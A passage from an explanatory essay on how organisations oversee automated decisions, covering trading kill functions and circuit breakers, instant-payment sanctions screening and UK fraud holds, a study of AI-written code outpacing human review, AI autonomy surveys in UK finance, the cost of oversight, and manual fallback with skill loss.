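The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities regulator, says that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset, though the function doesn't have to be a single button. To withdraw the right subset, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, something staff at Knight Capital couldn't quickly establish.

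A firm that cancels its unfilled orders still owns whatever it has already bought. An abrupt stop can also disturb the market if other traders depended on the firm's orders. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly conditions, and to have another way of managing their outstanding positions.

While the algorithms run, both the trader responsible and an independent risk function must monitor them. The monitoring system must produce alerts within five seconds. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so it would have made more than 7,000 before such an alert appeared. Only automatic limits can contain a failure in its first few seconds, though human monitoring can shorten a long one.

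Exchanges have their own controls in case many firms get into trouble together. US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. These circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) covers similar mechanisms at UK trading venues, which can also cancel trades if the mechanisms malfunction.

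A pause gives people time to find out what is happening, but a badly chosen one can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. It closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the circuit breaker. Because the two thresholds were so close together, investors who returned after the first pause had good reason to sell before the market closed.

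Traders and their firms therefore now exercise judgement mostly when setting limits, and they make mistakes there too. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, reports finding firms that left some order types out of their price controls, set unreasonable capital thresholds, or relied on a vendor's tools without understanding them. FINRA's more recent advice includes checking that temporary changes to credit limits revert on time and training traders on when to release an order that a soft block has stopped. Citigroup's London office had trouble with both a temporary threshold and soft blocks.

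### Payments in ten seconds or four days

Payments are harder to correct than trades because no exchange can cancel them afterwards. Even so, the EU and the UK have moved human review in opposite directions.

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires instant transfers in euros to reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to accept these transfers since January 2025 and let customers send them since October 2025. The ten-second limit conflicted with the usual way of enforcing sanctions, in which software compares the names on each payment with lists of sanctioned people and staff investigate possible matches. Many matches are false because people share names, and staff can't investigate a match in ten seconds.

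The regulation moves this check from the payment to the customer. Each bank must compare its own customers with the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and immediately after any change to the lists. It must not repeat that comparison during an instant transfer. If a customer who makes 30 payments a month shares a common name with someone on the lists, staff can investigate the match once, using the customer's documents, instead of clearing 30 separate alerts. But each bank now depends on the other bank having checked its customer properly. Screening under other countries' sanctions laws also continues, and may still delay some payments.

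A second check leaves the decision to the customer making the payment. Before the customer authorises a transfer, the bank compares the name they entered with the one on the recipient's account and warns them if the two don't match. This would expose many fraudulent changes of bank details in the supplier example, since the new account usually belongs to somebody else. However, business customers can opt out of the check when they submit many payments as one batch, which is how many companies pay suppliers. Customers can also cap their instant transfers, per payment or per day.

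The UK has given banks more time to review suspicious payments. A bank there normally has to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day, and most arrive within seconds. Since 30 October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody is defrauding the payer can hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day, but only if it needs the time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

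A fraud hold on payments is a review point with an escalation rule and a deadline. In an invented example, a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its software holds 1,000 payments, including 60 of the frauds. At 20 minutes per case, staff need about 333 hours to investigate them. The holds delay 940 legitimate payments. If staff recognise half of the frauds they see, they stop 30 of the 100, because the software's catch rate (60%) and the reviewers' catch rate (50%) multiply. Better investigators couldn't stop the 40 frauds that the software never held.

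UK banks also have a financial reason to investigate properly. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost.

The two approaches differ partly because the evidence for each risk appears at a different time, and review can move earlier only if the evidence is already available. A bank can check whether a customer is on a sanctions list before that customer pays anyone, but signs of fraud may appear only when the payment order arrives, for example when a pensioner suddenly sends their savings to a new account.

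### Twice the code and less discussion

Software companies usually have more time than banks, and they can often undo a bad change. Before a developer's change joins the main code, colleagues normally review it as a "pull request". In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

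The company reached its target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, but the number of people reviewing them didn't keep up:

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Volume of pull requests, relative to before | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers, relative to before | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
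| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests because the total number of pull requests also grew. Before the mandate, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. In the time the company once took to produce 100, it now produces about 310, and 99 of them have no human review, nine times as many as before.

Reviewers did at least as much work overall, commenting on about 65 of those 310 pull requests, up from 39 of the original 100. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while approving roughly twice as many as before without comment. This resembles what the queueing models predict when cases arrive faster than staff can study them. Some changes need no comment, so a silent approval isn't necessarily careless, but it leaves no evidence that the reviewer looked at the change.

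The effect on quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Much of the lost review may have been catching little, or these measures may be too coarse. They don't count outages or security holes, and they can't show whether the code will be hard to maintain in two years. He and colleagues treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out slower damage.

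This company's results also may not generalise, because it was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues can't be sure how much of the increase AI caused. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and that company-wide changes account for the rest of the doubling.

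AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company kept up by letting changes bypass human reviewers, and late in the study it began approving some automatically.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study at a large multinational, warns that heavier workloads can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers there said that AI reviews helped with quality and speed, partly by showing them where to look. The software company StrongDM has gone furthest, instructing its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". This policy is easier to defend for changes that the company can test automatically and reverse within minutes than for changes that delete customer data.

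### How much financial firms let AI decide

Financial firms have been more cautious, at least in what they report. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms reported that about 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

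In the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey, which had 196 respondents, most firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy (Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*, 2026). Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

The two figures of 2% can't show whether anything has changed since 2024, because the first is a share of AI uses and the second is a share of firms. If the second figure is based on the 105 firms that completed the full survey, as Legal 500 says most detailed findings are, it represents about two firms. Those firms could still matter a great deal if they are large, since the ten biggest users accounted for 62% of all the AI systems that firms rated as highly important.

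JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times story relayed in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Orders may still go out without a person approving each one, because a firm can keep AI from choosing trades and still run conventional algorithms that place thousands of orders within preset limits.

Firms may also struggle to set good limits for systems they didn't build. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the most important AI systems in the 2026 survey. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A faulty update from one supplier could therefore send bad cases to reviewers at several banks on the same day.

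Some firms want to rely less on human approval. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at meetings in late 2025 said AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and that several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Sarah Breeden also argues against requiring human approval for every action. The firms have an interest in cheaper controls, but they also know best how many cases their staff can handle.

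### What oversight costs

In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, writes that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. This figure has circulated widely. The software vendor meshIQ repeats it in *Why Most Enterprise AI Agent Programs Overspend and What Actually Fixes It* and describes the oversight as experts reviewing output before it goes live.

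Both took the figure from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026). McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, doesn't say in the article how many banks or agents it examined or how it measured the costs. It also doesn't say that the review happens before anything goes live. The figure is best treated as an informed estimate for one kind of agent.

If the cost estimate is roughly right, firms could save more by reducing the cost of oversight than by reducing fees for running the language model, which made up 20 to 25% of variable costs. Using the midpoints of the estimated ranges, halving those fees would cut variable costs by about 11%, while halving the cost of oversight would cut them by about 36%. McKinsey recommends redesigning workflows so that fewer cases need an expert and each review is simpler.

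The share spent on people is a poor guide to whether a bank reviews too much. If model fees halved and nothing else changed, that share would rise to about 82% with no increase in review. It also excludes fixed costs, such as pay for the staff who maintain the agent, and, most importantly, the losses that reviewers prevent.

McKinsey also expects experts to review 10 to 20% of cases when a bank's agents sign up new customers. In its illustration, the full cost of signing up a customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even with two to four teams of people overseeing the work. On those numbers, the bank would still save most of what it used to spend even if oversight were its largest running cost.

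### Carrying on by hand

There are often too few people to take over when the software stops, although many continuity plans assume that they will. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a day and a trained person can process one by hand in ten minutes. Twenty people working eight hours would complete 960, or just under 10% of the normal volume. To process a quarter of the normal volume, the company would need 53 people. A realistic plan would therefore specify which payments to process first.

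On 28 August 2023, the UK air traffic control system's flight-planning software couldn't process one flight plan and shut itself down, as designed, to avoid passing bad data to controllers. Staff entered flight plans by hand, but they could manage only about 60 an hour, a small fraction of the usual rate. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

Loss of skill makes the shortage worse. The most discussed recent evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which reports on four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The doctors used it for some examinations and not for others. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of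 the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

A fall of about a fifth in three months is large for 19 experienced doctors, and it would be worrying if the software caused it. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Even when the doctors used the software, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before it arrived, which suggests that something besides lost skill may have contributed.

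Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next steps and recognising a failed instrument.

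A payments clerk with the equivalent loss would remember how to enter a payment but could no longer tell whether an invoice looks wrong. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of loss at an accounting firm where software had handled clients' fixed assets for years. Staff relied on it so heavily that they no longer understood the task well, and neither they nor their managers fully noticed until the firm stopped using the software. The study covers only one firm, but that firm's work is much closer to paying suppliers than flying or medicine is.

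These studies suggest that approving a machine's output does not prepare staff well to do the job themselves. A company that plans to fall back on manual work should have staff process some real cases from the original documents, without seeing the software's answer, and time them. If they take 20 minutes per payment where the plan assumes ten, the 20 people in the example can complete only 480 a day. RTS 6 requires trading firms to test their continuity arrangements every year, even though they can often stop trading and manage the positions they already have, an option that a bank responsible for paying people's wages does not have.

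### Four arrangements compared

The supplier example lets us compare four ways of running the same workflow. The 10,000 payments, their errors and the costs match the earlier cost comparison, but reviewers now catch 50% of errors, in line with the experiments. Each review takes two minutes.

In the third arrangement, the company can send a new account no more than 5,000 dollars in total during its first month. An unpaid supplier should have complained by the end of that month. In the fourth, staff check a random 2% of payments the next day. In the bad batch, a fault corrupts all 300 changes of bank details instead of the usual ten, and the first payment to each wrong account averages 5,000 dollars.

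| Arrangement | Speed | Cost of an ordinary batch, including errors (dollars) | Loss on bank details in the bad batch (dollars) | Recovery |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Approve every payment | Slowest, with 333 hours of checking | 210,000 | 3 million | Staff know the cases, but the service stops without them |
| Escalate changes of bank details | Fast for 97% of payments | 241,200 | 3 million | Few staff practise, and on few cases |
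| Limits and a kill switch | Fast up to the cap | 190,000, plus delays | 1.5 million | The cap contains the loss, but somebody must find the fault before restarting |
| Review a sample afterwards | Fastest | About 340,000 | 1.5 million if the sample exposes the fault, otherwise 6 million | The first payments have gone, but staff can stop later ones |

The cap does well here partly because the fault is where its designer expected one. If delaying each of the 290 correct changes cost 50 dollars, the cap's total for an ordinary batch would rise to 204,500 dollars, barely less than the total for approving every payment. Even without delay costs, approving every payment becomes cheaper than the cap if reviewers catch more than about 56% of errors, a rate well within the range found in experiments.

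Sampling afterwards rarely catches isolated errors but is good at revealing a widespread fault. The sample has about a 10% chance of exposing at least one of the ten wrong bank details in an ordinary batch, and about a 95% chance of exposing at least one of the 300 in the bad batch, for 800 dollars of work. Somebody still has to recognise that the error is part of a pattern and stop the next batch.

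The arrangements also work well together. If the company keeps the cap and has people review changed bank details, an ordinary batch costs 166,200 dollars before delays, and the loss in the bad batch falls to 750,000. The 300 reviews take ten hours, whereas approving everything takes 333 hours. Trading firms use much the same combination, with automatic limits on every order and people deciding on the few that the limits stop.

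### The numbers nobody publishes

The comparison uses invented figures because no organisation discussed here has published a full set of real ones. Regulators require order limits and kill functions, but they don't publish how many bad orders these stop or how many good ones they block. The UK's rule on delayed payments would be easier to judge if banks reported how many payments they held, how many of those were fraudulent, and how often investigators released a fraudulent one. The Bank of England's surveys count firms and AI uses, so a system that makes ten decisions a day can count as much as one that makes a million.

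There is also very little evidence on recovery. Continuity tests should show how many cases staff can process by hand and how many they get wrong, but firms rarely publish the results. He et al. had unusually detailed records but still couldn't observe the outages or defects that followed when human review decreased.

Writing in The Business Times, Pan sensibly asks for evidence on where human intervention catches material problems, where it changes what an agent does, and where it only adds delay. Firms could produce some of this evidence as they automate. For example, a bank could remove a review point from different branches at different times and count the errors, losses and repair hours in each, much as He and colleagues compared developers who adopted AI in different months. Comparing the branches without the review to those that still had it would show what the review had been catching.
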